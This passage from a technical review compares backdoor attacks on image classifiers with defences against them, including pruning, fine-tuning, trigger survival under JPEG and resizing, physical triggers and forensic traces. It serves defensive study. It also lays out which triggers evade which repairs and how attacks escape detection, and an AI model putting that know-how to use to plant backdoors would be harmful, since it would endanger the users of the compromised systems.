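TRIM cut a blended trigger's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.1%, even though the pattern covers the whole image and leaves no single region to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that when a trigger has several separate parts, removing some of them weakens the rest enough to change the classifier's answer, and the same may be true of blended triggers. TRIM was least effective against input-aware triggers, which still worked 16.3% of the time. The tests did not include WaNet or LIRA, whose changes to the image are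 much fainter. The version of TRIM for large photographs is slow, taking about six seconds to fill in one region.

A defender who runs the training can screen the training set instead. One such method, CT, trains the network on the suspicious data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels destroy the normal link between what a picture shows and its label, but leave the link between trigger and target label intact. CT then flags as suspicious any image whose label in the training set the network still predicts. In Xu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, CT found all 2,500 images with a patch and wrongly flagged 1,568 of the 47,500 clean ones. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use CT, because it needs the full training set.

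### Pruning and fine-tuning

Repair methods change the network and do not need to identify the trigger first. One such method, pruning, removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. In a convolutional network, these are usually channels, each of which applies one small detector across the whole image.

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which neurons to remove:

- Fine-pruning removes those that stay nearly silent on clean images, then trains the network further.
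- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the weights and removes the neurons that are most sensitive to it.
- Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the network unlearn its clean task and then recover it, which exposes neurons that the clean task does not need.
- Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) calculates from the weights how much each channel could amplify a change in its input, and removes the channels with unusually high values. It uses no images at all.

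All four methods assume that removing the backdoor's neurons will do little harm to clean accuracy. A faint trigger doesn't necessarily break this assumption, and may help the defender, because the network has to amplify a weak signal more. A trigger that imitates the target class is a bigger problem, because the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition. An image-specific trigger could in principle use different neurons for different images.

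Fine-tuning trains the whole network further on clean images. The plain version has an obvious weakness. If the network already labels clean images correctly, and the backdoor hardly affects them, the gradients give little reason to change the weights that detect the trigger. FT-SAM changes the objective to

min over θ of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e) ]

One repair method trains the network to stay accurate under the worst possible change to its weights, up to a set size. This tends to reduce unusually large weights, which backdoors often rely on. I-BAU searches for image changes that mislead the network and trains it to resist them. FST pushes the network's features away from those of the backdoored version. BTI-DBF(U) first recovers a trigger by inversion and then trains the network to ignore it, so the repair fails if the inversion finds the wrong pattern.

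### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

Xu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, though not in every combination. Their main results cover all 12 attacks for only nine repair methods, four based on pruning and five on fine-tuning. The published tests of the five model detectors among the 17 defences use an attack that the researchers designed themselves.

The table shows average attack success rates for seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10, where the default poisoning rate was 5%. BppAttack is an invisible attack that slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

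| Attack | Before repair | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blended cartoon | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |

All nine methods reduced the success rate of WaNet's backdoor to 4.9% or less, and the input-aware attack survived only slightly better, even though its triggers vary from image to image. The clearly visible cartoon trigger survived much better on average, but the result depended heavily on the method. Its success rate was below 1% after ANP or CLP and essentially 100% after fine-pruning, FST or BTI-DBF(U).

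In the table, the AdvDoor and Narcissus backdoors, whose triggers imitate the target class, survived pruning and fine-tuning better than the patch did. A trigger's effect inside the network seems to matter more for repair than its visibility, whether the trigger is optimised or hand-made.

The next table compares the repair methods. Clean data is the share of the training set that the defender needs, and the accuracy lost is the average over the twelve attacks. Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed if its success rate falls below 60%. This is lenient towards the defence, since a trigger that works half the time would still be dangerous.

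| Repair | Clean data | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 0.9 | 5 of 12 |
| ANP | 1% | 1.9 | 11 of 12 |
| CLP | None | 2.0 | 10 of 12 |
| RNP | 1% | 3.8 | 11 of 12 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1% | 2.0 | 7 of 12 |
| FT-SAM | 1% | 1.8 | 12 of 12 |
| I-BAU | 1% | 4.2 | 10 of 12 |
| FST | 1% | 2.1 | 10 of 12 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 5% | 3.4 | 8 of 12 |

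FT-SAM alone defeated every existing attack. Using about 500 clean images, it left none with a success rate above 24.0%. The methods that reduced accuracy the most were not the most effective. For some attacks, RNP reduced accuracy much more than it did on average, in one case from 92.7% to 78.6%.

Xu and colleagues designed their own attack to avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few neurons. At 5% poisoning, its average success rate stayed above 90% after both kinds of repair.

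The results for existing attacks were less reassuring on larger images. The researchers tested eight of these attacks against three repairs on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using a more recent network design. WaNet kept an average success rate of 49.2% and the cartoon kept 18.2%, reversing their order on CIFAR-10. WaNet's average again combines very different results, with success rates of 0.7% after FT-SAM, 47.3% after I-BAU and 99.8% after CLP.

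AdvDoor kept at least 61.3% against each of the three repairs tested on the ImageNet subset, and 98.9% against FT-SAM. The finding that every existing attack fails against some defence therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but not for the ImageNet subset, at least with these three repairs. The comparison did not include LIRA on any dataset.

### Strong responses in a few neurons

To look for the strong internal responses that they expect faint triggers to need, Xu and colleagues used a measure called trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel k, it is the average over clean images x of

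‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖₂

where fₖ is the channel's output and T(x) is the image with the trigger added. They calculated it for 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18. In backdoored networks, some channels responded far more strongly than any channel in a clean network.

The researchers also removed the channels with the highest TAC values, because a strong response does not prove that a channel carries the backdoor. For each of ten attacks, they found a cut-off at which the attack largely stopped working but clean accuracy stayed high. This is good evidence that a limited set of channels carries these backdoors, separately from the clean task. Removing channels this way is not a practical defence, because calculating TAC requires the trigger.

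The experiment provides less evidence about whether faintness causes the concentration. The attacks differ in many ways besides the size of their triggers, and the network could concentrate a backdoor because its trigger is easy to learn. A direct test would train one attack at several trigger strengths and measure how the responses change, but the published comparison does not include one.

### Traces in images, features and weights

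Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured these traces more systematically in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette (a ten-class set of larger photographs). Their main results come from ResNet-18, with further tests on VGG16 (an older convolutional design) and a small Vision Transformer. Two of the four researchers also worked on the comparison of repairs.

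The image measures were the norms, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and several other scores. One of the feature measures was the silhouette score, which compares an image's distance to its own group, clean or triggered, with its distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

For the weights, they used TAC and the upper limit from CLP on how much a channel can amplify a change. They also introduced a combined measure, TUP. For each channel, TUP divides the trigger's effect in the backdoored network by its effect in a clean one, then multiplies the result by the channel's amplification limit. It divides by the effect in a clean network because a large change to the image alters the responses of any network.

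The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, where all five attacks had success rates of at least 98.5%. TAC is the highest value in the last convolutional layer, and TUP is the average over that layer.

| Trigger | L2 | Silhouette | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, at test time | 9.98 | 0.49 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Blended cartoon | 4.92 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Patch | 2.84 | 0.51 | 3.9 | 16.2 |
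| WaNet | 1.42 | 0.38 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| BppAttack | 0.53 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 21.0 |

The two triggers that change the image least leave the strongest traces when measured by TAC, as Xu and colleagues' explanation predicts. But the visible patch leaves a stronger trace than WaNet when measured by TUP. Narcissus has the lowest TUP of the five, probably because its trigger also produces a strong response in a clean network. This response would be expected from a trigger that imitates the target class, and may be why pruning had so little effect on Narcissus.

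The feature measures can also disagree. At low poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, Narcissus had a silhouette score of about zero, while WaNet's was 0.38. On a second measure, which compares the overall distributions of the features, Narcissus scored higher, at 1.90 compared with 1.62 for WaNet. One reason is that WaNet's triggered images form separate clumps according to their original class. The silhouette score treats these clumps as one loose group, even if each lies close to clean images of the target class. The researchers added a measure that checks each original class separately.

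Averaging can hide a trace, as it does for an attack called DFBA, which edits the weights directly and puts the backdoor in a single channel of each layer. DFBA's TAC on CIFAR-10 was 413, compared with 14.3 or less for the other nine attacks. But its TUP was only 10.2, lower than the patch's, because TUP is an average that includes hundreds of channels the attack did not change.

Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the measures. A value of 1 means that two measures put the attacks in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. Within each dataset, the average correlation was 0.69 between two image measures, 0.61 between two feature measures and 0.50 between two weight measures. Feature and weight measures had a correlation of 0.42, but image measures had almost none with feature measures (−0.09) and a weak negative one with weight measures (−0.28).

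A trigger's faintness is therefore almost no guide to how well its images blend in among the features. Fainter triggers tend to leave somewhat stronger traces in the weights, but a correlation of −0.28 is far from a strict trade-off. That correlation is also less certain than the 76 tested combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate might suggest, because they come from only ten attacks and changing the poisoning rate usually doesn't change the test trigger.

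Failed attacks can look stealthy by these measures. On the Vision Transformer, WaNet's success rate was 22.1% and BppAttack's was 3.5%, and both left small traces in the features because the network had hardly learned them. When the researchers excluded the 15 of 76 combinations with success rates below 60%, BppAttack still left the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch the smallest in the features, and Xu and colleagues' attack the smallest in the weights. However, Adap-Patch's result is based on only two successful combinations, and the measures of the weights do not apply to Vision Transformers.

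Tajalli and colleagues also compared the measures with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They found that, after adjusting for the dataset and the attack's initial success rate, leaving a small trace helped an attack mostly against defences that look for that kind of trace. No single measure predicted the outcome for all ten defences. This study did not test LIRA either.

### Repairs tested on LIRA

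*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tests a new repair method on six attacks, including LIRA. The method tries to estimate trigger-activated changes (TAC) without having the trigger. It uses the features just before the output layer, which computes class scores as weighted sums of those features.

For each class k, the method looks for the shortest vector s that would move every clean image into that class when added to its features:

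minimise ½‖s‖², with (wₖ − wⱼ)·(φ(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here φ(xᵢ) is the features of image i, and wₖ is the list of output weights for class k. Unlike a search over pixels, this problem has a single best solution that standard software can find. If one class needs an unusually short vector s, the defender takes that class to be the target. The repair then trains the network to classify images correctly even when s is added to their features.

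The search doesn't involve pixels, so the trigger can be a patch, a warp or faint noise. The method does assume that one shared shift in the features can approximate the trigger's effect on all images. This assumption held well enough for LIRA. On CIFAR-10, the vector for its target class was 2.62 standard deviations shorter than the average, while the next shortest was only 0.34 standard deviations shorter. The method identified the target in all 18 combinations of attack and dataset. However, the cut-off for flagging a class differed between datasets, and the main results include only one clean model per dataset, so they do not establish how often the method raises false alarms.

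The table shows how several repair methods performed against LIRA on CIFAR-10. The defender had 5% of the training set as clean data. Before repair, the attack success rate was 100.0% and the network's clean accuracy was 94.3%.

| Repair | LIRA's success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0.2% | 93.9% |
| CLP | 3.9% | 88.6% |
| ANP | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| RNP | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| FT-SAM | 0.5% | 93.1% |
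| FST | 19.9% | 93.9% |
| New method | 0.1% | 92.8% |

Two other methods, TSBD and SAU, left attack success rates of 93.8% and 0.9% respectively. LIRA's trigger is invisible, but fine-pruning, one of the oldest repairs, removed the backdoor almost completely and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. ANP, which stopped eleven of the twelve attacks in Xu and colleagues' comparison, had no effect on LIRA's backdoor.

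Over all six attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM did slightly better than the new method, with an average attack success rate of 2.0% against 2.4% and a clean accuracy of 92.9% against 92.2%. On GTSRB, the new method did much better than FT-SAM, leaving an average attack success rate of 2.4% compared with 34.1%, although SAU left only 0.1%. The new method can reduce clean accuracy more on harder data such as Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.3% in the network with a patch backdoor.

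The results for WaNet differ sharply between the two comparisons, although both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found that RNP reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 3.2%, while Iwahana and colleagues found that it was still 87.8% after RNP. After CLP, the rates were 2.1% and 100% respectively. Clean accuracy in Iwahana and colleagues' CLP test was 10.2%, so the repair had evidently produced a network that labelled almost everything as the target class. The two groups used different poisoning rates and different amounts of clean data. Whether a repair works seems to depend on details like these as well as on the kind of trigger, so a single result is weak evidence about either the repair or the trigger.

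### Other patterns that still work

All these tests measure whether the original trigger still works after the repair. Abad, Franch and colleagues asked whether other patterns could still make the classifier assign images to the target class. They measured the average change the original trigger made to the features. Then, for each image, they used gradients to look for a different pattern that produced the target label and moved the features in the same direction.

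The researchers used 5% of the training set as clean data to repair CIFAR-10 networks with BAN, which fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its neurons. They also tried neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains the backdoored network to imitate a clean one. They trained that clean network on the whole unpoisoned training set, so NAD needed far more clean data than BAN.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
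|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended cartoon | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that the repairs neutralised the trigger but left the backdoor in place. The new patterns might instead be ordinary adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. In the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, a standard adversarial search that did not use the backdoor direction, with changes of at most 8/255, produced the target label for at least 97.0% of images in three of the four cases. For the input-aware backdoor, the figure was 22.3%.

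The shared direction in the features does not show whether a pattern uses the backdoor, because any pattern must move an image's features towards the target class to get the target label. The researchers found that the standard search reached similar success rates and moved the features in a similar direction.

They also tried training the networks to ignore the new patterns. On CIFAR-10, the patterns' success rates stayed above 95% for the patch, WaNet and cartoon backdoors. This could mean that the backdoor is hard to remove. It could also happen in a network without a backdoor, because each pattern was made for a single image, and learning to ignore the patterns on some images might not protect others.

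The researchers trained clean networks and confirmed that the original triggers worked on them only at about the rate expected by chance. However, they do not report a needed control, which is to run the same search for patterns aimed at the target class on those clean networks. If that search also succeeded on about 80% of images, the repaired networks would be no more vulnerable than ordinary ones. A much lower rate would be good evidence that part of the backdoor had survived the repair.

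## Evidence from conditions closer to real use

In most of the experiments described so far, a program added the trigger to an image and passed the result straight to the classifier. In real use, people take images with a camera, save them as files, compress them or resize them. They also alter the models they download. A faint trigger works only if it survives these steps.

### Rounding to whole colour levels

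Saving a triggered picture in an ordinary file rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. If LIRA's colour values run from 0 to 1, the levels are about 0.0039 apart, and rounding removes changes smaller than half a level (just under 0.002), including the smallest in LIRA's range. A change of 0.005 is nearly 1.3 levels, so it rounds to one level and keeps about four-fifths of its strength.

LIRA's limit was 0.005 in the main experiments and as low as 0.001 in others. *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as nearly optimal at 0.002. Whether these triggers would survive rounding depends on the scale of the colour values, which neither the supplement nor the LIRA paper gives. Programmers often rescale the values to run from −1 to 1, or subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the full range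 for photographs. The table converts LIRA's limits into colour levels for each scale.

| LIRA's limit | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −1 to 1 | Divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 levels | 0.13 levels | 0.06 levels |
| 0.002 | 0.51 levels | 0.26 levels | 0.13 levels |
| 0.005 | 1.28 levels | 0.64 levels | 0.32 levels |

Rounding removes every change below half a level. The main setting could therefore survive on the first two scales but not on the third, and 0.001 would not survive on any of them. Doan and colleagues write that larger images still look unchanged at a limit of 0.1. This weakly suggests that the scale was not 0 to 1, where that limit would allow changes of about 25 levels, though the generator may not have used the whole limit. If the third scale is the right one, LIRA's viewers would have seen identical pictures on an ordinary screen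 and could only have guessed.

LIRA's training procedure passes the generator's output to the classifier without rounding it, and neither document reports a test on saved images. The 100% success rate at the main setting may therefore also depend on unrounded numbers.

Triggers can also be built from whole-level changes to pixel values. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes one that adds or subtracts a single level so that most values become even after a fixed rescaling and rounding. The attacker builds a check for this pattern into the network's architecture. The trigger survives when the image is saved in a lossless format, but most photographs are stored in lossy ones.

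### Compression, resizing and blurring

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine texture, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step set for that pattern. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people are less likely to notice errors in them. A trigger hidden in fine texture is therefore in the part of the picture that JPEG discards first.

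With the standard settings for brightness at quality 50, JPEG rounds uniform brightness to a multiple of 16 and the finest pattern to a multiple of 99. Suppose one trigger raises and lowers alternate pixels by 4 levels, in a checkerboard, and another brightens every pixel by 4 levels. The two triggers have the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The checkerboard contributes about 26 to the finest pattern. In a smooth part of the photograph, which has almost no such texture of its own, this rounds to zero and the trigger is removed. The brightening contributes 32 to uniform brightness, which is a multiple of 16, so it survives.

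*LADDER*, whose search treats stealth and robustness as separate objectives, tests this difference. The researchers searched for triggers among low-frequency patterns, which change slowly across the picture, and separately among high-frequency ones. They then processed the triggered CIFAR-10 images just before classification. The table shows attack success rates, with a patch and a relabelled version of Narcissus for comparison.

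| Processing | Patch | Narcissus, relabelled | High-frequency trigger | Low-frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 15% | 4% | 6% | 95% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98% | 89% | 9% | 90% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 93% | 70% | 8% | 80% |
| Strong brightening | 92% | 84% | 13% | 83% |

Over all eight kinds of processing in the experiment, the low-frequency trigger averaged 90.2% and the high-frequency one 7.3%. (The paper gives 17.6% for the high-frequency trigger, but that average includes the unprocessed images and the 90.2% does not.)

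The low-frequency trigger was also very faint, with an L2 norm of 0.32 on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.28 that LIRA's main setting allows on a scale from 0 to 1. Small triggers are therefore not always fragile, and the norm alone does not predict which ones will survive. The experiments did not include LIRA, although the paper's overview lists it as not robust to image processing.

Processing every image as a defence can lower accuracy on clean images. In the network with the patch backdoor, the slight blur removed most of the patch's effect but reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 66.2%. JPEG compression at quality 90 removed almost none of the effect and reduced clean accuracy only to 89.0%.

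*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an attack that leaves the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the success rate of a one-pixel checkerboard below 1% at every strength tested. A coarser checkerboard still reached 67.9% at quality 50 and the highest strength.

These JPEG tests mainly measure whether the trigger still works at test time. A data-only attacker also faces a problem earlier, because the poisoned images may be compressed before training. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both clean and poisoned images with a neural network designed for compression, then trained classifiers on the results. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for three invisible attacks and two classifier designs. FTrojan adds fixed patterns at medium and high frequencies.

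| Attack after compression | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 13.1% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 16.7% |

WaNet survived compression best on ResNet-18, possibly because its warp moves whole edges, but that advantage almost vanished on MobileNetV2. The compression method made less difference. On ResNet-18, WaNet's success rates were 75.1% and 77.0% with two conventional formats.

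The weakened triggers could still reduce clean accuracy, as did the noise pattern that was too faint to learn on Tiny ImageNet. With ResNet-18, WaNet's clean accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 93.6% for a clean network.

When the labels were left correct, Narcissus succeeded only 17.3% of the time on compressed traffic signs. That is far below its results in the JPEG tests above, but those tests used relabelled images, a different dataset and compression at test time. Li, Chen and Chen also report that an attacker who controls the compression can make a trigger survive it.

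Resizing has a similar effect to blurring. If software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each 2×2 square of pixels, a one-pixel checkerboard cancels out, while a uniform brightening is unchanged. Laboratory attacks often avoid this by adding the trigger after resizing. LIRA's main experiments, for example, shrank GTSRB's traffic signs, which range from 32 to 250 pixels across, to 32 by 32 before the generator computed a trigger. An attacker who submits a full-size photograph has to add the trigger before resizing.

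### Triggers in front of a camera

An attacker who cannot alter the image file has to put the trigger into the scene. Experiments of this kind have mostly used visible objects or marks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday wearable items, such as a scarf. The researchers photographed people wearing them, added the pictures to the training data of three common face-recognition networks and found that the attacks were effective overall. Earrings failed as triggers, which the researchers attributed to limits on what the networks are sensitive to.

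Later experiments have tried printed and projected triggers. *BadCLIP++* (2026) printed stickers resembling QR codes, put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit and food packages, and photographed them with two phone models. It notes that an ordinary printer changes the colour saturation, roughens the edges and slightly alters the size. These errors matter little for a bold black-and-white sticker, but could easily obscure a pattern that differs from its surroundings by one or two levels.

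*LaserGuider* (2024) uses laser light projected onto a traffic sign as the trigger. Networks trained on computer-drawn imitations of the light responded to the real light as reliably as networks trained on photographs of it. The difference between a digital trigger and a physical one can therefore be small, at least when the trigger is bright and simple.

A faint pixel-level pattern also has to line up with the camera's pixels. Suppose that in the linear example the classifier's weights, and hence the aligned trigger, form a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. With a budget of 8/255, the trigger raises the score by 1.74. If the camera's movement shifts the pattern one pixel to the side, every sign reverses and the trigger lowers the score by 1.74. After a half-pixel shift, each camera pixel averages one raised value and one lowered value, so the trigger has no effect. If the squares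 were eight pixels wide, the trigger would keep three-quarters of its effect after a one-pixel shift.

Image-specific triggers have an additional problem because a physical trigger has to be in place before the camera takes the picture, but LIRA's generator needs the finished image to compute the trigger. The attacker cannot know the exact distance, angle, light and sensor noise in advance. A universal trigger avoids this problem, but it still has to work after being printed and photographed.

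*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes from published experiments that physical triggers can work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. It also concludes that better-hidden patterns are often more fragile.

Physical attackers may therefore conceal triggers in other ways. Sunglasses, for example, are visible but unremarkable. *FIGhost* (2025) proposes fluorescent ink on traffic signs, partly because permanent stickers affect every passing camera and don't let the attacker choose when to attack. Neither method requires the trigger to be small by any norm. Invisible digital triggers are more plausible where the attacker supplies the image file, for instance by uploading it to an online service.

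### Models that users change

Users may also alter the classifier itself, for example by storing each weight with 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory. This rounds each weight to one of at most 256 values, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier had a success rate of 94.9% at full precision and above 90% at 8 bits, and the rate remained high at 4 bits.

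Fine-tuning changes a model much more. Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign detector kept part of its backdoor after its last layers were retrained, and *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker publishes a "teacher" model that does not yet include the target class, but is trained so that triggered images produce much the same features at a chosen inner layer as images of the target. A user later adds the target as a new class, such as a new employee in a face-recognition system, and trains only the last layers on clean photographs. Those layers learn to recognise the target's features, so the trigger begins to work.

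The attack succeeded 100% of the time on faces, irises and traffic signs and 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits. On faces, the classifier's clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for one built from a clean teacher, so a user with a clean model for comparison might have noticed a difference. The trigger was an optimised but visible square covering 4% of the image. On traffic signs, random patterns used in its place succeeded less than 20% of the time.

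This attack depends on the user leaving the early layers unchanged. In the face-recognition test, the backdoor was in the 14th of 16 layers. When the user's training changed any layer before that one, the success rate fell to 0%, because the later layers received different inputs and the trigger no longer produced the target's features. Jin and colleagues put the older attack's initial success rate at 99%. They report backdoors that survive fine-tuning of the whole model on related tasks, with success rates of up to 97%.

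Training every layer is therefore a useful precaution but not a guarantee. It also requires more data. Yao and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they trained more layers on the same number of images. In this attack, the attacker publishes the model, and users usually follow the publisher's advice on which layers to leave unchanged.

There is some indirect evidence on whether a user's ordinary fine-tuning would remove LIRA's backdoor. In the LIRA paper's supplement, pruning the least active neurons did not remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier. Iwahana and colleagues used their version of fine-pruning as a deliberate repair, and it reduced LIRA's success rate to 0.2%. The supplement describes pruning neurons step by step but does not mention the further training that normally follows. If that training explains the different results, ordinary fine-tuning might remove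 the backdoor too, but the two tests may also differ in other ways.

### What an attack in use would leave behind

Reports of "malicious models" can refer to two different problems. Some model files contain code that runs when a user opens them and can, for example, steal passwords. A backdoor in the weights needs no such code and only changes the classifier's answers. A scanner can search a file for suspicious code, and some formats store only numbers and so leave no room for it, but neither precaution reveals what the weights have learned. The number of malicious files found on a model-hosting site is therefore not an estimate of the number of backdoored classifiers. (The even-number trigger described earlier falls between the two, since its mechanism is in the network's design, where someone who reads that design could find it.)

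An attack through the weights might leave very little evidence. Suppose a classifier with a clean accuracy of 94% processes 10,000 images, ten of which carry a trigger. It will misclassify about 600 of the clean images. That number typically varies by about 24 in either direction by chance, so ten more errors from the triggered images would not stand out.

An investigator who suspected a particular image would still need the exact file that the classifier received. Compression and resizing make faint triggers unreliable, and they can also destroy the evidence of one that worked. If the operator had kept only a compressed or resized copy, the trigger might be gone and the classifier might label the copy correctly.

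Inspecting the model is an alternative, but the available methods only sometimes succeed. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) looked for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct trigger was among their method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. Faint noise is harder to look for this way because it is not an object that an inspector could name and try. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that trigger inversion can stop working once a model's weights are stored in 8 bits, so inspectors have good reason to ask for the full-precision version.

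A small number of confirmed incidents would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, unless operators had kept the original files and inspected their models. Visible triggers are more likely to be discovered by accident, because a trigger such as sunglasses is something people already wear. A pattern whose pixel values a generator has computed to within one or two intensity levels will almost never occur by chance.
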